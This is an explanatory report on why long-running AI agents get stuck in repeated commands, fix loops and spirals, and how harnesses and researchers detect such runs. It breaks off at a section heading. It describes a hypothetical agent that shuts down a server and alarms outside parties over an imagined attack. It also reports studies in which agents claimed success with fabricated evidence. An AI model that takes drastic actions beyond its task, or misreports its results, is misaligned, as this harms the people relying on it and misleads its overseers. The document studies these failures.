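# Repetitive fix loops and behavioral spirals in long-running AI agents

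## How a long-running agent works and how it gets stuck

Fix loops and behavioral spirals are failures in which an AI agent working for a long time without supervision keeps acting but stops making progress on its task. It continues to issue commands, edit files or send messages, sometimes for hours. It may repeat a single command, try one repair after another for a fault that lies elsewhere, or misread a harmless error and respond with increasingly drastic steps.

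In this report, an agent is a large language model (LLM) that works on a task by repeatedly choosing actions and reading their results. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is any program the model may call, such as a command line, a file editor, a web browser or an email account.

### One step of the cycle

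The model takes in text, produces more text, and retains nothing afterwards. Any information it needs about the state of its task must therefore be in the text it receives before each step, which is called the context. A second piece of software, the harness, does everything else. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness controls what the model receives, which tools it may call, how results come back, and when the run may stop.

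Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in the code of a small online shop. The test requests an item's price from a test server, a practice copy of the shop on the same machine, and fails with the message "connection refused". The cause is a simple mismatch that the agent doesn't know about. Someone changed the server's settings last week, so it now listens on port 8080 (a port is a numbered address within a machine), while the test still calls port 8081.

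The harness first assembles the context: general instructions, descriptions of the tools, a few facts about the machine, and the developer's request. The model reads the context and produces either a final message or a request for a tool call. Here it asks to run the price test. The harness runs the command, and the environment (the machine with its files and programs) returns an observation, in this case the test's output, including the error. The harness then appends the action and the observation to the context and passes the longer text back to the model, which chooses the next action. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) describes the same sequence for Manus, a commercial general-purpose agent, and reports that a typical task takes around 50 tool calls. A run's trajectory is the full record of its actions, observations and any written reasoning, in order.

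Engineers call this ordinary cycle the "agent loop", which is unfortunate, because "loop" is also the name of a failure inside it.

The cycle normally ends when the model writes a message without calling another tool. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this as the stopping rule of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other harnesses add a cap on the number of steps. Neither rule measures progress, so unless its designers add a separate check, a harness treats a run that is making no progress the same as one that is nearly finished.

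Many agents also write out their reasoning, or "thinking", before they act. In this text, the model interprets the last observation and weighs what to do next. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes an open-source agent, OpenDev, that first calls a model with no tools available to produce the reasoning, then makes a second call to choose the action. OpenDev separates the two because models with tools available tend to act quickly instead of thinking deeply. It adds the reasoning to the conversation, and Codex also carries earlier reasoning forward into later calls. So if the model writes at step 3 that the test server must be starting too slowly, that sentence can be part of what it reads at step 4.

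### What stays in the context

A failed action normally stays in the context word for word. Bolin explains that in Codex, each new context is an exact copy of the previous one with the latest step added at the end. mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal coding agent for research, keeps a linear history, so the text that the model reads is the same as the trajectory.

Failed commands stay in an agent's context partly because removing them costs money. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted to numbers. If the first context has 10,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, the model reads 59,000 tokens at step 50 and 1,725,000 over all 50 steps, because every step rereads the entire history. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. To avoid most of this cost, providers store the computation for text the model has already processed, but they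 can reuse it only if the new context starts with exactly the same text. Ji gives the 2025 prices for Claude Sonnet as $0.30 per million stored tokens and $3 per million fresh ones. Removing a failed command from step 5 would mean paying the full price again for everything after it.

The other reason is that a failure is evidence. Ji advises developers to leave wrong turns in the context so that the model can adapt to them, but this is in tension with the same essay's warning that models imitate whatever pattern of behavior their context contains. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a harness by its aim of giving the model "everything useful and nothing irrelevant or misleading", and a failed repair could be useful, irrelevant or misleading.

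Some harnesses shorten observations instead of keeping them word for word, because they can be very long. OpenDev cuts error messages to 200 characters before adding them to the history. When an output exceeds 8,000 characters, it moves the text to a file and leaves a 500-character preview with a note on where to find the rest. An agent in such a harness may see only the start of an error message and miss the informative part that came later.

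Even with trimming, a long run eventually reaches the context limit, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call, including its own output. The usual solution is context compression, also called compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of the context with a summary and the run continues. Codex does this automatically once the token count passes a threshold. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes a summary that keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details but drops redundant tool outputs. It then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. OpenDev starts replacing old observations with short references when the context is 80% full and summarizes the conversation only at 99%.

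A summary always loses something, and nobody can know in advance which detail will matter ten steps later. Bui reports that early versions of OpenDev summarized the whole history and lost file paths and variable names, after which the agent referred to files that did not exist. When only the recent messages were kept, the agent lost track of the user's goal after about ten turns. Repeatedly summarizing summaries also accumulated errors. Some designs limit the damage by making compression reversible. Manus may drop the content of a web page but keeps its address, and OpenDev saves the full conversation to a file that the agent can open again. This helps only if the agent reopens the page or file. In the price test example, a summary might read "server starts too slowly, several waits tried, test still failing". That summary states the agent's guess as fact and leaves out the outputs that were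 evidence against it.

### One failing test, three ways to get stuck

The agent has run the price test once and has read "connection refused". From here the run can go wrong in several ways.

In the simplest case, the agent keeps rerunning the test with the same command and getting the same error. This is a loop, in which the agent repeats an earlier action and gets the same observation. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes such a step as adding no new information. An exact definition has to specify what counts as "the same". After ten reruns, the context holds ten copies of the same command and error, and the agent still hasn't opened the settings file.

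The agent may instead guess that the server starts too slowly and the test calls it before it is ready. This is a reasonable first guess. The agent patches the test to wait one second before calling, and the test still fails. It then increases the wait to ten seconds, has the test retry the call five times, raises the test's overall time limit, and rewrites the startup script so that the server launches earlier. These are five different patches, so a program that searches the run for repeated edits would find none. But all five rest on the same wrong diagnosis. The test is calling a port where the server is not listening, so waiting longer cannot help. This is a fix loop. In another form of it, the agent undoes one patch to try another and later returns to the first.

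In the third version, the agent takes "connection refused" to mean that somebody is blocking the connection. It searches the machine's network log and finds a dozen refused connections to port 8081 within ten minutes, all of them its own attempts. It mistakes them for an intrusion and writes to warn the shop's administrators. It is Sunday and nobody replies, which the agent takes as a sign that the attackers control the mail system. It shuts down the test server to protect customer data, although the server holds none, and writes to the hosting company to demand an emergency response. By now the agent has stopped mentioning the price test in its reasoning. This is a spiral, a run in which a mistaken belief leads to ever more extreme actions, each building on the last and moving further from the task. Every step would be more or less reasonable if the server were under attack, but the agent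 never checked whether it was.

In all three runs, the agent keeps working without learning anything new about the real state of the task. An action is informative to the extent that different possible causes would produce different results. The agent learns nothing about the cause by rerunning the test again, because a wrong port, a slow server and a hostile intruder would all produce the same error.

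The fix loop is subtler because its attempts provide some information. If slowness were the problem, a ten-second wait should have helped, so the second patch's failure was evidence against the diagnosis. The agent then looked for another way to wait, and later failures added little to that evidence. In the spiral, the agent keeps getting observations, many of them new, but they concern the supposed attack rather than the failing test, and the agent produced some of them itself.

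These patterns overlap. A run can begin with reruns, turn into a fix loop and end as a spiral, so more than one of these terms may apply to it.

An agent can fail repeatedly and still make progress. A more successful agent with the same test might also fail several times. It checks that the server process is running, which rules out a crash. It waits thirty seconds and calls again, and the call is refused, which makes a slow start unlikely. It then looks up which port the server is using, finds 8080, and compares that number with the one in the test. Each attempt removes a possible cause and so changes what is worth trying next, although someone who counted only failed calls would have trouble telling this run from the bad ones. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a guide to building automated coding cycles, tells designers that a repeating cycle is justified only when the result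 of one turn changes the next action.

Repeating an identical command can be useful. A single rerun can show whether a test fails at random. An agent waiting for a long build may deliberately check every minute whether it has finished, because it expects the answer to change.

### SWE-bench and the resolve rate

Software repair is convenient for studying stuck agents because a program can check the result. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known collection of such tasks, filtered about 90,000 code contributions to 12 popular Python projects down to 2,294 tasks. Each task begins with an issue, which is a bug report or feature request that a user filed on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository (the project's complete code) as it stood before the human fix. It has to produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines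 to change.

Diagnosis matters so much here because an agent has to find a small fix in a large codebase from a short description. On average, an issue has 195 words and a codebase has 438,000 lines, while the human fix touched about 33 lines in one or two files. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) points out that the issue text may also leave the root cause unclear. When it does, an agent can settle on a wrong diagnosis and keep patching.

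OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of hidden tests that the patch must pass. One set fails on the original code and passes once the fault is fixed. The other passes both before and after a correct fix, and is there to catch patches that break something else. The agent doesn't see either set, so it has to rely on the project's existing tests or tests it writes itself, and it can finish fully confident in a patch that fails the hidden tests.

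A task counts as resolved only if every hidden test passes. *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) assigns each task *i* a result *r*ᵢ, which is 1 if it is resolved and 0 if not, and defines the resolve rate over *N* tasks as the average, (*r*₁ + … + *r*_N) / *N*. An agent that resolves 400 of 500 tasks has a resolve rate of 80%.

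A defective task can also cause the 0. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human experts had screened for fairness. OpenAI audited 138 of these tasks that one of its models often failed, and found serious defects in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the 138. One test, for example, imported a function by a name that the issue never mentioned. An agent can keep revising a correct patch for such a task without ever resolving it. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on this subset, partly because of these defects and partly because leading models had seen some of the solutions in training.

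A run whose patch misses one unusual case and a run that issued the same command two hundred times both count as 0 in the resolve rate, so telling them apart requires reading the trajectory.

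## What counts as a loop and how it is detected

A program can detect some stuck runs in a set of trajectories, but someone first has to define when two steps count as the same. In the DeLoop paper, Chen and colleagues require both the action and its result to match.

### The formal definition

Let *a*ₜ be the tool call at step *t* and *o*ₜ the observation that comes back. The function κ rewrites a call in a standard form, so that extra spaces or a different order of arguments make no difference. The signature of step *t* is the pair

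*x*ₜ = (κ(*a*ₜ), *o*ₜ)

and the step is a repeat if *x*ₜ = *x*ᵢ for some earlier step *i*. The two observations must agree byte for byte. A run loops if it contains at least one repeat, and an agent's loop rate is the percentage of its runs that loop.

The paper's example comes from CodeGym, a collection of programming puzzles that an agent solves by calling tools. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool searches from a given cell for an online server that the agent hasn't marked as visited, and another marks a server. The agent searched from row 3, column 0, and the tool returned that same cell, "3,0". This signature was new. After several turns of useful work, the agent ran the same search twice more and got "3,0" both times, so those two steps are repeats. The search had to return the same cell because the agent had never marked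 the server there. The loop ended later in the run, when the agent marked it.

A run counts as looping if it contains even one repeat, and other steps can come in between. A run with a single repeated search therefore gets the same label as a run that issued one command two hundred times. When the harness compressed their history, Qwen3-8B's looping runs averaged 6.5 repeats and failed 85% of the time, compared with 68% for its other runs. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the failure rates were 48% for looping runs and 12% for the others. Task difficulty probably explains some of the difference, since harder tasks tend to take more steps and every step is another chance to repeat.

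A repeated call can add new information if something relevant has changed since the earlier one, so Chen and colleagues' description of a repeat as adding none doesn't always hold. If the agent with the failing price test edits a file, reruns the test and gets exactly the same error, the rerun is a repeat, but the agent has learned that the edit didn't help. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a benchmark of how coding agents work, avoids this problem by counting a duplicate step only when there has been no "substantive state change" between similar calls. However, deciding which changes are substantive is much harder to program than comparing bytes.

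Chen and colleagues also used a looser definition that counts near-duplicates, in which the agent calls the same tool again with slightly different arguments, or with different arguments that return an identical observation. With the full history in the context, 75.7% of tasks contained at least one near-duplicate, and the odds of failure on those tasks were 0.68 times the odds on the rest. Most near-duplicates seem to be ordinary searching, so a detector that flagged them would mainly interrupt healthy runs.

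The definition deals less well with what they call "productive repeats", in which the agent makes the same call but gets a new observation. These steps don't count as repeats, but the odds of failure were 2.00 times as high on tasks with them as on tasks without them, compared with 1.62 times for exact loops. A new observation therefore seems to be weak evidence of progress.

### Rules in working detectors

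A harness that watches for loops during a run can't intervene at the first repeat, because agents sometimes have good reasons to repeat an action. Developers therefore set a threshold for repeats, and must also choose whether to compare results or only calls.

Bui added a detector to the terminal agent OpenDev after seeing agents read the same non-existent file over and over. OpenDev computes an MD5 hash of each call's tool name and arguments. A hash is a short string that is always the same for the same input, so two calls with equal hashes are almost certainly identical. OpenDev keeps the hashes of the last 20 calls, and if any hash occurs three times, the detector fires before the third call runs. The hash doesn't include the result, so the detector counts identical calls as repeats even if they return different results.

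OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, checks for three calls to the same tool with identical input and by default asks the user for permission to continue. According to the version 2 documentation, this check is not currently among the permission settings. OpenRouter's *doom loop detection*, part of a software kit for building agents, also compares only inputs, but it counts a repeat only if the model calls again after receiving the result. Five identical calls sent at once therefore count as one. A call to the same tool with new inputs interrupts the count, but calls to other tools don't.

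OpenHands, another open-source coding agent, has an *agent stuck detector* that also compares results. It flags a run when the same action returns the same observation four times in a row, or when the same action produces errors three times in a row. It also flags two action-observation pairs that alternate for six cycles, three consecutive agent messages without user input, and repeated errors from exceeding the context limit. The detector looks only at what has happened since the last user message. It treats the agent's written reasoning as part of the action, so under the documented rule it would miss an agent that issues an identical command four times but words its reasoning differently each time.

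The personal-assistant agent OpenClaw allows more repetition before it intervenes. According to OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection*, it keeps the last 30 calls and warns after ten calls with the same tool and arguments. It blocks the pattern at 20 calls, but only if the results are also identical. After context compression, a separate guard ends the run if the agent's next three calls are identical and return the same result.

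OpenClaw's main loop detector is off by default, and its documentation says flagship models rarely need it. OpenRouter's detector is also off by default. *Module loop_guard*, written by a developer outside Anthropic and OpenAI, says that Claude Code and Codex have no loop detection and simply "trust the model".

Exact matching misses an agent that wanders without ever issuing the same call twice. Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, look for this in finished runs. Their program, TraceProbe, first sorts every action into one of nine types, such as searching, reading a file, writing a file or running a command. It then applies fixed rules to the sequence:

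- A search loop is at least ten consecutive searches or file reads, with no file write and no test or other validation command among them.
- Re-read churn means reading the same file at least three times within ten actions without writing to it in between.
- Tool oscillation requires at least two cycles on one file in which the agent reads it, writes to it and reads it again, where the write failed or a later write replaced it.

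None of these rules compares observations, so reading ten different files can count as a search loop even if each file contains something new. An agent getting to know a large codebase will often do this. Shu and colleagues found search loops in 41.1% of the runs that resolved their issue, so the rule can't serve as an alarm on its own.

### Hard cases

An agent that checks every minute on a slow build gets "still running" each time, so by the formal definition every check after the first is a repeat. OpenDev would block the third check and OpenHands could flag the fourth, and both would be false alarms. OpenClaw has a separate rule for known polling tools, but that rule is also triggered by a lack of change, so it only delays the false alarm.

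One solution is to take timing into account. The detector described in *loop detection*, a page by the developer Allen Hutchison, fires by default when an agent makes three identical calls within 30 seconds. It would not flag the once-a-minute check, but it would also miss any stuck agent whose calls come more than 15 seconds apart, which is common when the command is a test suite that takes a minute to run.

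A flaky test sometimes fails at random, and the sensible number of reruns depends on how often it does so. If it fails by chance 30% of the time, two failures in a row are unremarkable (9%), but three (2.7%) or four (0.8%) are unlikely. A couple of reruns are worthwhile, but the agent learns very little from more, so thresholds of three or four are about right here. The formal definition is too strict, because it labels the run a loop at the first rerun with the same output. If the test failed by chance 90% of the time, four failures in a row would be 66% likely, and all these thresholds would be too low.

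Now suppose the price test prints how long it took. The first run ends with "failed in 0.41s" and the next with "failed in 0.39s". The agent has learned nothing, but the observations are no longer byte-for-byte identical, so the formal definition counts no repeat, even after a hundred runs. OpenHands ignores an event's recorded time but compares the content of the observation, so a time printed in the output would probably keep it from detecting the loop too. OpenClaw discards a command's duration and process number before comparing results. OpenDev catches this loop because it ignores the result.

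A changing value in the call causes the reverse problem. If the model puts a new timestamp in the arguments each time, OpenDev's hashes all differ. OpenRouter lists this among the loops its detector misses by default, and lets developers name the arguments that matter for each tool. That works if the developer can predict which arguments will vary.

AtomCode, another coding agent, used to have a loop detector that matched similar calls. According to a comment in the source file *loop guard*, it wrongly stopped batches of commands for inspecting files on a remote machine, so the developers removed it. After finding a run in which the agent had issued the same compile check 22 times, they wrote a new detector that requires identical arguments and identical output. It should produce fewer false alarms, but it would miss a repeated command that prints the time, because the output changes with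 each run.

Oscillation between two patches is harder to detect than it sounds. Suppose the agent applies patch A, replaces it with patch B, and then goes back to A, running the test after each change. The formal definition covers the return to A if the editing tool gives the same confirmation as before. OpenHands' alternation rule doesn't apply, because it covers two alternating steps and the test runs make this a four-step cycle. TraceProbe's definition of tool oscillation does apply if the agent rereads the file after each edit, but it can only be used in hindsight because it depends on whether a later write replaced the earlier one.

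OpenDev would stop this run at the sixth call, when the agent issues the test command for the third time. The repeated command alone triggers the detector, so OpenDev would stop an agent at the same point even if it tried three different, sensible patches and ran the same test after each. Under the published rule, the ordinary cycle of editing and testing causes a false alarm whenever three test runs fall within 20 calls.

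The most serious gap is a fix loop in which no action repeats, such as the five patches for a supposedly slow server in the price test example. Suppose the agent also varies the test command slightly each time, to print more detail or to run one part alone. Every call is then new, so the run contains no loop under the formal definition, and the detectors in OpenDev, OpenHands, OpenClaw and AtomCode do not flag it. TraceProbe does not report a search loop either, because the agent keeps writing files and running tests.

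A looser measure of similarity might detect the repeated pattern of editing and testing. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) represents each step as 36 numbers and compares stretches of three, five or eight steps. If three consecutive stretches of the same length all lie within a fixed distance of each other, the method reports a loop. A long series of edits and tests could meet this condition even if the agent is carefully ruling out one cause after another.

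To separate them, a detector would have to compare the diagnoses behind the patches, which means interpreting text. Some systems use a model for this kind of judgment. *CANDID* (2026), a method for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing, first applies a fixed rule for repeated or cyclic actions, then has a model confirm that the run is stagnating. The model can dismiss a false alarm such as the slow build, but it can't catch a fix loop that has no repeated actions, because the harness calls it only after the fixed rule has fired.

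### Loops written into the program

In all these cases the repetition came from the model's output. The harness did not force the agent to rerun the price test. Sometimes, though, the programmer has written the repetition into the code around the model, and the run can go on forever even if the model would otherwise stop.

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls these infinite agentic loops and defines one as a path through the program that keeps triggering model calls, tool calls or other agents without an effective condition for stopping. One example is LiteRAG, an open-source project whose planning code requests a plan from a model. If the code can't parse the answer, it discards the error and sends the request again, with no limit on attempts, time or tokens. Another example is a virtual assistant that NVIDIA published as a template for developers. When the model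 returns an empty answer, the assistant's code adds the instruction "Respond with a real output" to the context and calls the model again, so each attempt has a longer context and costs more.

Both programs have an exit, but only the model's output can trigger it. A model that keeps returning malformed plans will keep LiteRAG running, even if every plan is different and a detector for exact repeats would find nothing.

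Because the fault is in the code, a tool can find it before anyone runs the agent. Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a program that reads an agent project's source code and maps which parts can trigger which others, including connections made through a framework (a library of ready-made agent components). It looks for cycles that contain costly operations, such as model calls, or that keep adding to the context or other stored state. It then checks whether a limit covers each cycle as a whole, since a cap on an inner agent's turns isn't enough if the outer code can restart that agent indefinitely.

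Researchers applied IAL-Scan to 6,549 agent projects written in Python. The code analysis produced 340 candidates, which GPT-5.5 narrowed to 74 findings. Two of the researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 68, spread over 47 projects. The root cause of all 68 was that no dependable limit on steps, retries, time or cost covered the repeated path. The most common forms were retries after an error without a cap (17 findings), tool calls without a limit (16) and conversations between agents without a maximum number of turns (14). The six false positives did have a limit, such as a framework's default of three iterations, but it was set in a place that IAL-Scan couldn't connect to the loop.

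The 47 projects are about 0.7% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because IAL-Scan handles only eight frameworks and missed seven failures that the researchers found by checking extra alerts from two other model-based methods. The researchers confirmed each finding by reading the code and establishing that it could run without limit under the wrong conditions, so the count is weak evidence of how often such runs happen in practice.

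A cap of 100 steps would remove this fault from a program, but the agent could still spend all 100 steps rerunning the price test. Hou and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases because a lack of progress that depends on the model's decisions is not visible in the source code.

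## Failed repairs in software-engineering runs

Detectors that look for repeated actions miss fix loops in which every patch is different, so researchers have mostly studied these loops by reading finished trajectories. Failed runs clearly contain more repeated repairs than successful ones, but it is much less clear whether the repairs cause the failures or hard tasks cause both.

### Early studies

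SWE-agent, a coding agent from 2024, often broke the code it was trying to fix. It would introduce a syntax error, such as wrong indentation, and then edit the same lines repeatedly. Its developers used a language model to classify the causes of failure in 248 runs where SWE-agent, using GPT-4 Turbo, had not resolved the issue. The model attributed 23.4% of these failures to repeated failed edits. Recovery also became less likely as failed edits accumulated. An edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but only a 57.2% chance after one failed attempt. A failed edit may make the next one harder, but the same drop would appear if some edits were simply harder than others, since harder edits are more likely to fail the first time.

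In 2025, researchers trained an open-weight model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, mostly on successful runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More than 25% of the new model's runs on SWE-bench Verified contained at least ten uses of the same command in a row, compared with less than 4% of Claude's. Runs with such a sequence failed 89% of the time, compared with about 60% for the model overall. The count ignored arguments, so viewing ten different files in a row qualified. Most of the longest sequences consisted of such views rather than repairs.

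The researchers then changed the harness to break up the repetition. It warned the agent after four views in a row, or after six uses of any other command, and suggested searching instead. If the agent carried on, the harness discarded the repeated command and made the model choose again, up to ten times, until it picked a different one. Long repetitions became much rarer, but the agent resolved 38.4% of the issues, down from 40.2%. Variations on the method gave similar results. The researchers suggested that repetition may be a symptom of the model's difficulty with a task, not a cause of failure.

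Stronger models seemed to repeat themselves less. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organization METR, compares 31 failed runs by GPT-4 1106, a model from late 2023, with 32 failed runs by a newer model. The newer model was markedly better at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating unsuccessful actions. All 63 runs failed, so a model can largely stop repeating itself and still fail, probably on harder tasks.

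The trend does not hold for every pair of models. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) had a model classify about 42,900 runs of a coding assistant that developers at Meta use in their daily work, and found loops in 5.21%. They defined loops broadly, to include similar tool calls in a row, repeated edits to one file, and the agent's failed attempts to fix errors it had introduced. The rate was 2.18% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.59% with the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. Developers may have given Opus harder work, and the figures don't adjust for that.

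In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) labeled how each thought, action and result related to the next in 120 trajectories from three agents. In failed runs by RepairAgent, which used GPT-3.5, 11.3% of actions repeated the one before, compared with 5.3% in successful runs. Failed runs also often contained several proposed fixes in a row, with no searching or explaining in between. In its written reasoning, the agent repeatedly noted that it needed a new fix without asking why the last one had failed. The sample included only about ten successful runs per agent, so the percentages are rough, and Bouzenia and Pradel point out that their correlations don't establish a cause.

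### A wrong diagnosis, step by step

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a short run in which an agent works around the same imaginary problem several times. The agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro in a minimal harness called MiniSWE, had to create a shared directory at /srv/shared and set rules for who could use its files.

The agent first tried to create the directory with sudo, which runs a command with administrator rights, and got the error "sudo: not found". This means only that sudo isn't installed, which is common on small virtual machines where the user is already the administrator. The agent took it to mean that it lacked administrator rights.

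In its second step, the agent sent two commands on one line, joined by an operator that runs the second only if the first succeeds. The first created /srv/shared without sudo, and the second used sudo to add a group of users. The same error about sudo came back, so the first command must already have created the directory. This proved that the agent had the necessary rights, but the agent had to infer it from the error.

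The agent instead concluded that it wasn't allowed to create /srv/shared. It moved the project to /tmp/srv/shared, in the temporary directory, and again used sudo to add the group and two users. It got the same error and decided that it couldn't create directories there either. It then said it would add the group and users without sudo, but the command shown for this step is identical to the previous one and still uses sudo. A detector for exact repeats would have counted this step but none of the earlier ones.

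Over the next six steps, the agent did nearly all the work correctly but in the wrong place. It created the shared directory inside its own home directory, set the owner and group, and applied the access rules. Its check then showed that all the rules were in place. The check also showed that the directory was under /root, the administrator's home, so the agent had almost certainly been the administrator all along.

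Trying each new location was a sensible response to a lack of permission, but the agent never checked whether it lacked permission. It could have found out in one step, either by listing the contents of /srv or by checking which user it was running as.

In software repair, the error message often changes after each patch, which makes a wrong diagnosis harder to notice. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) describes three agents that worked on the same bug in SymPy, a Python algebra library that was giving a wrong answer when it divided certain polynomials. Two of them, OpenHands and Prometheus, blamed the way one function handled symbols. Prometheus changed that function, which made it call itself endlessly, and then added more code to deal with the new errors. It reasoned through several rounds without revisiting its original hypothesis. OpenHands also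 patched a series of increasingly unrelated errors, until its own tests gave the expected output. Its patch then failed an existing test of the division function, which contained the fault.

Each patch in these runs produced new output, so the agents were not strictly looping. But many of the new errors came from their own patches, and fixing them brought the agents no closer to the original fault. SWE-agent correctly guessed that the problem was in the division and resolved the issue with a fairly crude fix that compared the simplified result with the original.

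### What agents do after the decisive error

To find out how common such runs are, Zhao and colleagues annotated 1,794 trajectories from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out on the command line. Seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each ran in three harnesses, and 1,184 of the runs failed. A model drafted the annotations, and two people checked every failed run. Stronger models have since replaced all seven, so the percentages may not hold today.

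In each failed run, the annotators marked the decisive error, which determined the outcome, and the point of lock-in, after which the agent never recovered. In half of the failed runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7 and reached lock-in by about step 12. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so agents typically spent more than half of a failed run past the point of lock-in.

The most common cause was a false premise, an assumption about the task or the machine that the agent never checked. False premises accounted for 30.7% of decisive errors, missing knowledge for 24.0%, and misread output for only 4.4%. The line between false premises and misread output is not always clear. The sudo run is counted as a false premise, but one could equally say that the agent misread an error message.

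The annotators then sorted the failed runs by what the agent mostly did after lock-in. The middle column below gives each behavior's share of all agent steps after lock-in.

| Main behavior after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
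| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

The second row comes closest to a published count of fix loops. In these runs, the agent noticed a problem but made repeated, plausible repairs for the wrong cause. These runs made up about a quarter of the failures but used far more steps than any other group. Together with the runs that stuck to one failing approach, they accounted for 68% of the wasted steps.

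Of the failed runs, 18% ended soon after lock-in and 82% continued. The 82% is partly a result of how lock-in was defined. Annotators placed it in hindsight, at the point where the last chance of recovery seemed to have passed, and the agents had no such marker while they worked. If an agent kept trying and eventually succeeded, its run was counted as a success and has no lock-in point. The 82% therefore can't be used to estimate how often persistence is a mistake.

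The point at which a run locks in is also hard to detect while the run is still going. Zhao and colleagues gave a second model the opening part of 600 runs and asked it to judge whether each had already locked in. The model caught only 28.8% of the locked-in runs even when it knew the task's requirements, and 18.2% when it didn't. For runs with a false premise, knowing the requirements raised the share it caught from 15% to 32%.

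Failed and successful runs differed more in how agents responded to errors than in whether errors occurred. Among the successful runs, 71% had recovered from at least one error. Visible signs of error appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. The agent responded to at least one sign in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. Some of this gap probably comes from how the annotators counted responses. In failed runs they counted only responses before lock-in, which often came early, whereas in successful runs they counted responses up to the end.

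Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones 12. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an agent should reconsider its diagnosis once a repair takes much longer than a typical successful one. This is reasonable advice, but the difference could arise even if the extra steps do no harm. A successful recovery ends as soon as it works, while a failed one can go on until the agent gives up or reaches a limit. Easy errors also take fewer steps to fix, whatever the agent's approach.

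In 26% of failed runs, the agent at some point fabricated success, claiming a result and backing it with fake evidence. This is higher than the 15% in the table because many of these agents spent most of their remaining steps on something else. Fabrication began at or after lock-in in 84% of cases, and the median start was at lock-in. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that fabrication is a response to failure rather than a cause of it.

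The timing fits just as well if the fabrication itself prevents recovery. An agent that fakes a test result instead of continuing to work on a fixable error will not recover, and an annotator would place the lock-in at that step. Either way, a report of success after many repair attempts needs an independent check.

### Why long failed runs prove little

Majgaonkar and colleagues compared the lengths of successful and failed runs for their three agents on two subsets of SWE-bench. Failed runs were longer in every case, by 12.6% to 82.5%. This could suggest that agents fail because they get stuck making repairs, and that a long run is a bad sign.

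Failure can itself make a run long. A successful agent usually stops once it has a patch that seems to work, while a failing agent may continue until it runs out of steps. In an extreme example, Bouzenia and Pradel found that RepairAgent's failed runs lasted 40 steps on average and its successful runs 22. RepairAgent's harness allows at most 40 steps, so the average for failed runs mostly reflects the limit its developers set.

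Task difficulty can also make failed runs longer than successful ones. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps on every easy task and 60 on every hard one, whether or not it succeeds. If it attempts 100 of each and fails on 10 of the easy tasks and 60 of the hard ones, its successful runs average about 32 steps and its failed runs about 54. Failed runs are 68% longer, although the length of a run on any given task does not depend on the outcome.

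In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) had enough data to look for this effect, with 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents, nearly all of which had attempted the same 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They first compared each agent's failed runs with its own successful runs across all tasks. Failed runs were longer for all 19 agents, by 14.0% to 111.9%. The difference was largest for SWE-agent-LM-32B, the model with the long repetitions, and 53% of its failures ended at a limit on steps or cost. All 19 agents also took more steps on harder tasks, meaning those that fewer agents resolved.

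Mehtiyev and Assunção then compared successful and failed runs on the same task, leaving out the 55 tasks that no agent resolved and the 29 that every agent resolved. On the remaining 416 tasks, the relation reversed. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, and the successful runs were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks.

This does not mean that extra steps help. The second comparison removes differences between tasks but introduces differences between agents, as Mehtiyev and Assunção acknowledge. Suppose a strong, careful agent takes 50 steps on every task and a weak, hasty one takes 30. Successful runs will then be longer on most tasks, even if giving the weak agent 20 more steps would not help it. To control for both task and agent, researchers would need to run the same agent on the same task many times and compare its successes with its failures. This dataset has only one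 run of each agent on each task.

The number of steps is therefore a poor indicator of whether an agent is stuck, and what the agent does in those steps may be a better one. Agents that made their first edit later tended to resolve more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), and agents that spent more of their first ten steps on patches tended to resolve fewer (−0.78). However, these correlations come from 19 agents that use very different models, and a stronger model may both read more before it edits and succeed for unrelated reasons.

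Two 32-step runs on the same bug in Astropy, an astronomy library, show that a stuck run and a successful one can look similar. One agent, using Kimi K2, read the code first, made a series of failing patches, and eventually got a test to pass. The other, using GPT-4, made a patch in its first step and then alternated between new patches and runtime errors until the end. Stopping the first agent for repeated failed repairs would have lost a correct solution.

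### How much difficulty explains

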